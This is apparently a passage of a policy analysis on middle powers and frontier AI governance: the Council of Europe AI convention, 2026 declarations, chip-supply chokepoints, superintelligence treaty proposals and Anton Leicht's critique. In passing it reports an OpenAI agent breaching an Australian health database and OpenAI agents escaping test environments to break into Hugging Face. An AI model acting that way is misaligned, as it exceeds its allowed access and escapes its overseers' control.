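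Article 3 also contains broad exemptions. A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. National defence falls outside the treaty altogether. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption matters most for frontier labs, since it covers most of what happens before release. A lab has arguably made a model available for use once its own engineers work with it every day, but the treaty does not settle the point.

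Article 16, on managing risk, is the article closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These should include documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after major changes. The article doesn't specify any tests, dangerous capabilities or model sizes. A party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it can meet this duty by considering a ban and deciding against it. Because the provision covers uses of AI, it would suit a ban on scoring citizens' behaviour better than a limit on how capable a model may become.

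Other articles would affect ordinary users more. Under them, people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision and should have somewhere to complain. Governments should also try to ensure, where the context calls for it, that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and a company can satisfy that with a line of text on the screen.

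The convention relies on reports and discussion for supervision. Every party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and at intervals after that. The conference can discuss how to interpret the treaty, make recommendations and hold public hearings. Each party must also have a domestic oversight body independent enough to do its job. Governments are to settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means. The conference cannot fine a government, and it deals with a lab only if it invites one to a hearing.

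### Who has joined, and what a lab would have to do

The convention must be ratified by five signatories, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău. On 23 October the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

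The EU's ratification counts towards the five needed for the treaty to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately. That leaves 15 European signatories that could supply the three, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine, but also Andorra and San Marino. A handful of very small states could therefore bring the treaty into force, which would matter legally but put little pressure on AI labs. The signatories from outside Europe are Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States. South Korea and Brazil have not signed.

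The United States signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, under President Biden. Its signature still stood in October 2026, but it had neither ratified the convention nor declared how it would treat companies. Signatories are generally supposed to avoid defeating a treaty's purpose, but that is a very light duty when the treaty requires so little. Ratification looks remote. At the UN in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

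The convention does not yet require labs to do anything differently, and its entry into force would change little. In the EU, labs would only have to do what the AI Act already requires. Elsewhere, their duties would depend on the laws each party passed, and the United States would have no obligations unless it ratified the convention. The most likely practical effect is on sales to governments. A health ministry that must assess a chatbot's risks needs information that only the developer has. If enough ministries ask for it, the developer may prepare a standard set of documents for all of them, which would help the ministries but not change the model.

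The AI convention could also have an indirect effect through the European Court of Human Rights, without the US Senate's approval. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the court held that it could consult international treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights, even treaties that the country being sued had not ratified. Someone harmed by an AI system could therefore sue a government for failing to protect them and cite Article 16 of the AI convention as evidence of a common European standard. If the judges agreed, the government would have to regulate the company responsible more strictly. Such a case could take many years, and it would affect an American lab only in its European activities.

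### The two declarations of 2026

Støre and Stubb published their appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, in September. In November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
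| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
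| Main content | Testing before release and independent evaluation; common standards and shared incident reports; a possible new international institution | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents; shutdown mechanisms |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| Notable absentees | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil | United States, China, Google, Meta |

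The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the September Call's signers at its launch. There were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. The text stayed open to others, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, with France still missing. Most of the markets that would matter to a lab are missing, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Brazil. From the EU, only the Commission's president and eight national governments signed.

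On testing, the September Call is the more ambitious document. The leaders want testing before release to be "mandatory", and evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. But they address this demand to companies, and no leader promises to pass a law, so a company could drop a test it had made mandatory for itself. The other demands are even weaker. Governments should "further develop and coordinate" standards, and UN members should "explore" an institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The leaders don't define those thresholds or say what would happen to a lab that ignored them. They ask for testing before deployment, which leaves open whether a lab should test a model before its own staff start using it.

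OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, signed the Paris Call but not the September Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, describes promises on shutdown mechanisms, outside testing and incident alerts, but no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Five of the six governments had also backed the September Call, yet "mandatory" testing had become testing "where appropriate" seven weeks later. The governments may have accepted this change to get the two labs to sign. If so, they gave up the precision that would have made the text useful to a court or an insurer.

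The pledge on incidents may prove the most valuable of the Paris promises. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes it as a pledge to share warnings about serious incidents. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the breach dated from June but the government did not learn of it until September. A lab that had promised to share warnings would find such a delay harder to defend, and outsiders could at least tell whether it had kept its promise.

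Only Canada and Norway have signed both declarations and also signed the convention in their own names. Neither had ratified the convention by late October, though they don't need Washington's permission to do so. Some follow-up is under way, but none of it puts a duty on a lab. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain was not on the September lists, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records its agreement with Norway on 12 November to cooperate on AI security and international governance. The Dutch government, which backed both declarations, says in its AI strategy that international agreements are necessary to manage risks such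 as misuse, according to NL Digital Government.

### Attention without agreement

Earlier declarations had more powerful backers but weaker demands. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 included the United States and China, as Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI* reported. The signers mostly described risks and promised to keep talking. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed that a model able to help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons could pose "severe risks". The British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States among them, but not China. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from a summit in Paris, which China did sign. By late 2026 middle powers were asking for mandatory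 testing, and neither the United States nor China had joined them.

AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These events were a modest test of the idea that early texts help in a crisis. The United States rejected global governance, and the only agreement it reached was a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, outside the coalition's texts.

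Company leaders were more welcoming. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify labs' promises, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These requests overlap heavily with the September Call. Advocates can take this as a sign that the norm is already spreading among the people it should bind, though labs have an interest in common rules that also apply to their rivals, and they can ask for a rule without giving anything up. Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. That is a demanding standard, and employees and journalists could ask him for the evidence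 the next time OpenAI trains a model.

The number of competing texts may also weaken the norm. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed the General Assembly to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that Japan had launched earlier with other governments. Türkiye's foreign minister had signed the September Call, but President Erdoğan asked for a UN convention. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles from the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. A judge deciding what careful developers do would have several documents to choose from, and a lab's lawyers could cite the least strict one.

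### The gatekeeping objection

For many governments outside the rich world, the bigger worry is that a few countries might use safety rules to decide who gets advanced AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his remark with others from the same week. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have had a chance to shape rules for a technology that will affect them all. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also objected, though he opposes early regulation of AI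 by any government, including his own.

A coalition could become a gatekeeper if it accepted only frontier models that an approved institute had tested. Most of the institutes are in rich countries. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of testing bodies, and Latin America has no members. An Indian or Nigerian company with a powerful new model would have to get it tested abroad, for risks and in languages that foreigners had chosen. A limit on training would hurt latecomers more, because it would preserve the leading companies' advantage. If the coalition also restricted downloadable models, developers in poorer countries could lose the free models they build on and have to pay an American lab instead.

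After India's nuclear test in 1974, a group of supplier countries agreed to restrict exports of nuclear technology. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon afterwards became India's foreign minister, attacked the international nuclear order in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. The export controls may well have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but they also left the existing nuclear powers with a privilege that those countries showed little sign of giving up.

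Offering more countries a seat does not fully answer the complaint. Marie-Therese Png, in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), describes a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries take part in AI governance while the arrangements that harm them continue. The September Call is open to this criticism. Norway and Finland launched it and invited other leaders to endorse the text, not to amend it. Chile, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda had all signed the 2024 Seoul statement, but none was on the Call's launch list. Haste may explain some of these absences, since Støre was still phoning other leaders less than a week before the launch.

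Defenders of the coalition have a good answer to the question of who would bear the burden. A rule limited to frontier models would fall on a few very rich companies, and a Kenyan start-up that built a farming app on one of those models would not have to test anything. Poorer countries also have fewer people and less money to deal with a cyberattack or an epidemic that a badly tested model had made easier. The American government already acts as a gatekeeper. In June, for example, it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greatest risk was the gap in AI power between a few countries or companies and everyone else. His remedy was wider use of open-source tools, which would suit India and Nigeria but could conflict with strict control of dangerous models.

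The September signers tried to meet the objection. They said oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and that countries in all regions should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa signed, but the text provides no money for testing institutes in Africa and does not promise access to models. Three days later South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules", and linked this to the minerals the continent supplies. His government evidently saw no conflict between backing the norm and asking for more say over it. It could press for both in May 2027, when the UN holds its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York.

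## The case for stronger leverage through chips, equipment and a treaty

Lamola's link between Africa's minerals and its say over AI rules suggests a stronger form of pressure. Some advocates of a coalition would rather control what labs have to buy, because they doubt that a lab would slow down to keep its customers in Germany or South Korea, or to honour a declaration. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few countries, several of them middle powers, supply the machines, factories and materials for making them. Researchers use the term "chokepoint" for a production step that so few suppliers can perform.

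### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip starts as a design, usually by Nvidia or another American company. The design software is also mostly American, although Germany's Siemens sells some of it. Manufacturers then need ultra-pure materials, such as silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis of the geopolitics of chips, names Japan as the leader in these materials and in some of the critical machinery.

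Lithography machines print the circuits by projecting light through or off a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a chemical that hardens or softens where the light falls. The factory then washes and etches the wafer and repeats the process for the next layer. Finer circuits require shorter wavelengths of light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes how they work. A laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, which makes them emit EUV light. Air and glass would absorb this light, so mirrors guide it through a vacuum. Only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. ASML builds about 70 EUV machines a year. Their parts come from some 800 suppliers, according to IAI's *Stress-Testing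 EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026).

Most advanced chips come from foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9% and 5.4%. These figures include simple chips for cars and household appliances, and TSMC's lead in AI chips is larger.

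An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies dominate this market. Park (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, reports that in the same quarter SK hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and America's Micron 18%. Samsung's share was 21% three months earlier, so buyers can evidently change suppliers quickly. But most of its gain came from SK hynix, and South Korea's combined share rose from 79% to 83%.

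| Step | Main holder | Share | When labs would feel a cut-off (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-pure materials and some tools | Japan | Leading supplier | Weeks or months, as stocks ran out |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands, with German mirrors and lasers | 100% of machines | A year or more; sooner if ASML also stopped repairs |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | 72.5% of the foundry market | Months |
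| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 83% of revenue | Months |

A company's nationality is only a rough guide to which government can control it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links nine positions in the AI supply chain to companies based in Switzerland, but only one to Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a head office nor a factory is enough to give a government control. The Taiwanese company TSMC, for example, has factories in Arizona, where American law applies.

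Taiwan would be the most valuable member of a supply coalition and probably the hardest to recruit. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, which would complicate signing a treaty, and it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack.

### How supply could reach training

A lab needs chips to train and run even a model it never sells, so control over the chip supply could reach internal models that market rules barely touch. V in the earlier inequality would then be the value of everything the lab hopes to do with its next chips, rather than its profit from customers in member countries. For a frontier developer, that value is most of its future business.

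An outright ban on supplying chips would limit a lab's growth without giving anyone a say over what it does with the chips it already has. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has a million chips and plans to add another million every year. If supplies stop, it keeps the first million and can still train any model that it could have trained before. It can also move chips from serving customers to research, in which case the shortage would affect the public before it affected the company's internal projects.

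Selling chips with conditions would cost suppliers less and could achieve more. South Korea might license memory exports only for chips whose eventual owners record where they are, admit inspectors and let outside experts test their largest models, including those for internal use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why inspectors could enforce such terms. AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier training needs thousands of them, and few companies make them, so a training run would be harder to hide than a piece of software. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and then check how their owners use them.

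The conditions would have to bind each buyer in a chain of sales, though. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which often rent them to labs. A Dutch export ban meant for OpenAI would hit Taiwan first. To avoid this, the Netherlands would have to make TSMC pass the conditions on to Nvidia, and Nvidia pass them on to its customers. American export law already covers some foreign-made goods that use American technology, so the legal method exists, but no middle power appears to have used it against American labs. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* points out that export controls remain a national power, so the EU could not easily impose such conditions on its members' behalf.

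### American parts in a Dutch machine

The best evidence on whether a middle power gains influence from a chokepoint comes from a dispute over exports to China. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, an older type than EUV, to China. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments about the talks.

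At first sight, the Dutch did quite well. The United States restricted its own equipment makers' exports to China in October 2022, before the Dutch had agreed to any restrictions, and a senior American official called this a "down payment". The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but ASML kept shipping machines to China for the rest of the year, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

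The interviews suggest a less flattering explanation. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024, after American officials discovered how many machines ASML was shipping. Throughout the talks, Washington could have used its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad with American technology or software. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The Americans held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Some officials also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

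They had little to fear because ASML also depends on the United States. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, and ASML builds them under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The machines also contain American-designed chips. If the Dutch withheld EUV machines to pressure American labs, Washington could withhold the light sources, and ASML would soon be unable to make the machines for anyone.

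This case doesn't quite settle what a coalition could do. The Netherlands negotiated alone, while a group that included Japan and South Korea could threaten several steps of the supply chain at once and leave American companies with fewer alternatives. But the Dutch were only trying to resist an American demand, and it would be harder to make Washington accept foreign conditions on its own labs. The officials Dylan interviewed had also served a government unusually reluctant to coerce allies.

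Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage over a great power only if three conditions hold. The great power cannot replace what the middle power supplies, it would lose more than the middle power if supplies stopped, and it cannot force the middle power to back down by retaliating elsewhere. A coalition would help most with the first condition, because buyers could not turn from one member to another. It might do little for the second, because the suppliers' own economies would suffer badly. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and a government that stopped ASML's exports would put many of those orders at risk.

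ASML's declining business in China makes this problem worse. China accounted for 33% of its sales in 2025, according to Bruegel, but *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) puts the share at around a fifth of annual revenue. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling new machines to China and servicing old ones, under threat of American sanctions. As ASML loses Chinese customers, it relies more on chipmakers that supply American companies, and it would lose those sales by joining an embargo.

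Replacing ASML would take the United States years, which is the strongest argument for this kind of leverage. The EUV machine took decades of research and tens of billions of dollars. Canon has worked for years on a method that stamps circuits onto the wafer, but its stamps still wear out too quickly. China reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, although ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* says it was not yet commercially viable. China's effort also shows the risk of using a chokepoint. Being cut off gives a customer a strong reason to pay for a substitute, and the threat alone might be enough to start the search.

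Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, warns that when many countries build up such powers at once, each feels threatened by the others and responds in kind, leaving all of them less safe. Brookings likewise argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It recommends that they rely on mutual dependence to encourage restraint on both sides. That may protect their access to American technology, but it would not secure inspections of American labs.

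### Leverage for access and leverage for safety

Many proposals for using chokepoints aim to secure a country's supply of AI and have little to do with controlling labs. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. It advises a country that specialises to invest in one or two niches and offer what it makes to frontier labs in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

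Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explain when such a position would matter most. They sort possible futures by how fast AI advances and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. They call the future with fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". In it, huge amounts of computing power bring large gains, labs learn to stop rivals from copying their models, and the US government restricts foreign access to the best models. A middle power then needs something that Washington would be reluctant to lose. If the gap were small, a country without access could switch to a free model and lose little.

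They consider chokepoints useful in almost every future, so they want governments to build them up before knowing which future will come. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could foresee their importance for AI. But if the decisive advances took only a year or two, withholding new lithography machines might come too late to affect them, while withholding memory or finished chips would still hurt.

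Using leverage for safety would also be hardest in Chokepoint World. The US government would see its labs as military assets and would fight hardest against any foreign limit on them. A middle power desperate for access to models would be tempted to trade its supplies for access alone, and once it had promised steady deliveries, it could no longer threaten to stop them over a failed safety test. It would do better to ask for access and safety terms in the same contract. South Korea, for instance, could demand early access to new models together with the right to test them and publish the results.

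Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for funding applications, treats building leverage and using it to make AI safer as separate tasks. The foundation and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, expect to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Besides supply chains, they list capital, markets, diplomacy, skilled officials and researchers as strengths that middle powers could use. They also say middle powers could serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that check whether the great powers are keeping an agreement. The call makes no requests of governments. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, so the research it funds has barely begun.

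### A treaty against superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have a far more demanding plan. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement against building AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-member countries, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, members would jointly increase the penalties, from tighter export controls to full economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

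The treaty would list the forbidden kinds of research and the penalty for each in advance, so members would not have to decide on a penalty after each violation. Members would all act at the same time, so a superpower would have to spread any retaliation among them. But they would also have to restrict the American AI services that their own companies and hospitals use, which would burden them much more than testing models or paying for a shared institute. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the plan with an honest account of what it would take but sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy.

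The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that early members would not bear these costs while the group is weak. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would easily pass the GDP test, but they have only about 12% of the world's people. Adding either India or all three of Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan would be enough to pass the population test. These four countries are among those most worried about rich states acting as gatekeepers, and their support would probably depend on promises of access to safe AI. The 20 countries that launched the September Call have roughly 15% of the world's GDP and 6% of its population, so they would fail both tests.

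The threshold also doesn't depend on who controls the supply chain. Taiwan's 23 million people would add little to the population count, but a hardware embargo without Taiwan would leave most advanced chips on the market. A treaty that relied on chips would need a further condition, such as ratification by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Timing may be an even bigger difficulty. The paper predicts that trade pressure will work best early on, while each superpower can still be persuaded that joining would hurt its rival. Once a government believes that superintelligence is within reach and would give it total victory, it may accept almost any economic loss to build it. Yet middle powers are most likely to agree to such drastic measures when the danger looks close. The plan therefore requires their governments to act firmly before most voters see a need to.

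Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, would start with an agreement led by the United States and China. Their November 2025 draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 used 66 times the upper limit. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and move any large group into monitored sites. An unmonitored group could have no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

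An Executive Council would run the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would at first be its only members and would decide unanimously, so each would have a veto and the Netherlands and South Korea would have no vote. Other states with special leverage over AI development might join later. But the agreement would need some of them from the beginning, because inspectors could not track new chips without help from the countries that make them.

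The two plans could work in sequence. Conjecture and ControlAI see theirs as a way to push countries into a verification system like MIRI's. Only the United States and China can inspect most of the data centres that matter, so a supply coalition would eventually need their consent. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also argue that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A coalition that restrained American labs but left Chinese ones free would have the same problem, and most of the equipment it could withhold from China is already under export controls.

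### Building a frontier model together

Other advocates want middle powers to build their own frontier models instead of blocking supplies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool computers, data and researchers to do so. The EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States, but 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht put the cost at around $500 billion over four years and guessed that the project would need three million advanced Nvidia chips. Brookings reports that Noetra, the leading Japanese project, plans to use about 27,500. Washington could block the sale of the rest, so the project would need supply leverage to get started, even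 though Leicht regards it as a fallback if that leverage fails. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers against attempting such a project.

A joint lab would at first make its members stronger regulators. Officials could inspect it and learn from its staff how training works, and customers would have a substitute if the coalition excluded an American model. If the lab reached the frontier, however, its members would have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and would be tempted to relax their rules for it, the same conflict of interest that Washington has now. American companies could also dismiss strict rules as protection for a competitor. A cheaper model that hospitals and ministries could fall back on would give the coalition much of the benefit without turning its regulators into promoters of their own lab.

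## The case against trying to bind frontier labs from outside

A fallback model would help regulators stand up to an American lab, but some analysts think regulators should not try. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made the fullest case for this view in a January 2026 essay addressed to the AI safety movement, meaning the funders, researchers and campaigners who worry most about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many of them work in Europe, Britain or Canada and have tried to use those countries' laws and diplomacy to change what American labs build. Leicht thinks this was always unlikely to work and now does harm.

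### Why the old method may no longer work

Leicht's objection covers the EU's AI Act as well as treaties and embargoes. He counts even a law that only sets conditions for selling a model as an attempt to govern development if labs cannot afford to leave the market or to build a separate model for it.

Leicht thinks laws of this kind work best the first time. While few people are paying attention, mid-level officials can agree on technical provisions, and companies hire staff and build systems to comply. By the time senior politicians take an interest, the law is hard to undo. The GDPR may have succeeded this way, but each later attempt has met opposition sooner. Governments now see AI as too important to leave to specialists, and American officials watch closely for foreign rules that affect their technology companies. He doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more welcoming.

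A lab may put up with a foreign rule that is tedious, but if the rule becomes a burden, Leicht expects the lab to turn to the US government, which has many ways to put pressure on other governments. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that Washington might respond to a rival frontier project by imposing tariffs on unrelated goods or withholding intelligence. He said no clever AI policy could prevent that, because the only remedy was to be stronger in general.

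Such pressure would give each member of a coalition a reason to make its own deal. Leicht says the treaty proposed by Conjecture and ControlAI would greatly reward any country that defected. In the interview he made a similar point about a jointly built frontier model, saying that Britain, South Korea and Japan still feel fairly good about their relations with Washington and would hesitate to risk them. Coalition members would face the same temptation once a lab refused to take a shared safety test, though he was not discussing such a test in either case.

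Leicht also thinks that trying to bind American labs from abroad hurts the cause of AI safety. Safety advocates in the United States already have to deny that they want to import European regulation, and loud foreign campaigns to constrain American labs make that denial less convincing. In middle powers, the same campaigns ask governments to use their limited influence over Washington for a benefit that the whole world would share. Leaders who regard past efforts to export their values through law as a damaging mistake may then stop listening to safety advocates on other subjects. Leicht adds that many advocates have been reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race.

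### What he would have middle powers do

Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI they do not control, starting with its misuse. Criminals and terrorists may prefer to attack rich countries whose governments have been slow to build defences. He believes the EU cannot regulate the models, so he expects that well-advised European governments would pay for protection, such as tools that find and repair flaws in hospital software. Europe is already rearming, which makes the money easier to find.

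Leicht is just as worried about income. If AI replaces American workers, Washington can tax the companies that profit, but if it replaces German or Canadian workers, the profits might go abroad. People joke about Europe's slower growth when the gap is three percentage points, but Leicht considers a gap of ten or more a threat to a country's existence. Over ten years, a three-point gap would increase the faster economy's size relative to the slower one by about a third, while a ten-point gap would multiply it by about two and a half.

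The third danger is conflict. A country might attack because AI had given it a temporary military advantage, or because it feared falling behind. A chip-supplying country in economic trouble might try to halt AI development by cutting off exports. Leicht accepts that this leverage is real, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide.

The programme's positive proposal is to use AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a related argument that Britain and Canada should work together because each is too small to succeed alone. That plan also involves pooling expertise and standards, but its purpose is to put AI to practical use.

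Leicht suggests that countries trade data centres for access to the models. A country would help a lab build a large data centre quickly, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years, and the lab would promise to sell its models in that country on the same terms as in the United States. He prefers contracts with labs to agreements with the US government, which can reopen its deals over unrelated matters. In December 2025, he says, it brought food standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A lab that depended on foreign data centres would also have a reason to lobby Washington against restricting its exports.

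Leicht acknowledges that such a contract would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable to American customers too. His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that labs could resist a government that had decided to cut off foreign users for security reasons. Leicht replied that allies would also need to meet American security standards. A middle power's access would then depend partly on rules written in Washington.

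Leicht allows that middle powers might still affect what labs build if they first became strong enough by pursuing their own interests. His dispute with supporters of a coalition is therefore partly about what should come first. He also thinks it is probably good for some established safety organisations to continue their present work.

### Which premises can be checked

Some of Leicht's premises are factual, while others are predictions or judgements about what matters most.

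| Premise | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign technology rules succeeded because few people noticed them | Factual | The history of the GDPR and later EU laws |
| Labs can get Washington to fight a burdensome rule | Factual | Records of lobbying, threats and changes to the rule |
| Campaigns abroad discredit AI safety in the United States | Factual, but hard to measure | Polls and votes on American AI bills |
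| Coalition members would defect | Forecast | A dispute in which a lab refuses the coalition's terms |
| A Democratic administration would also resist | Forecast | The conduct of a future administration |
| National strength could restore influence over labs | Forecast | Whether countries with more AI infrastructure win safety terms |
| Resilience and growth deserve the effort now spent on labs | Judgement about priorities | Evidence can inform it but cannot settle it |

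The history of the GDPR only partly supports Leicht's account. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to the draft, and American companies lobbied hard against it. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance put data protection on front pages, which helped the law's supporters. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models were also prominent, since lawmakers agreed on them a year after ChatGPT's release and over objections from France, Germany and Italy. Public attention can therefore help a law pass. Leicht's point is stronger for enforcement, because a prominent law gives a hostile foreign government an obvious target for years.

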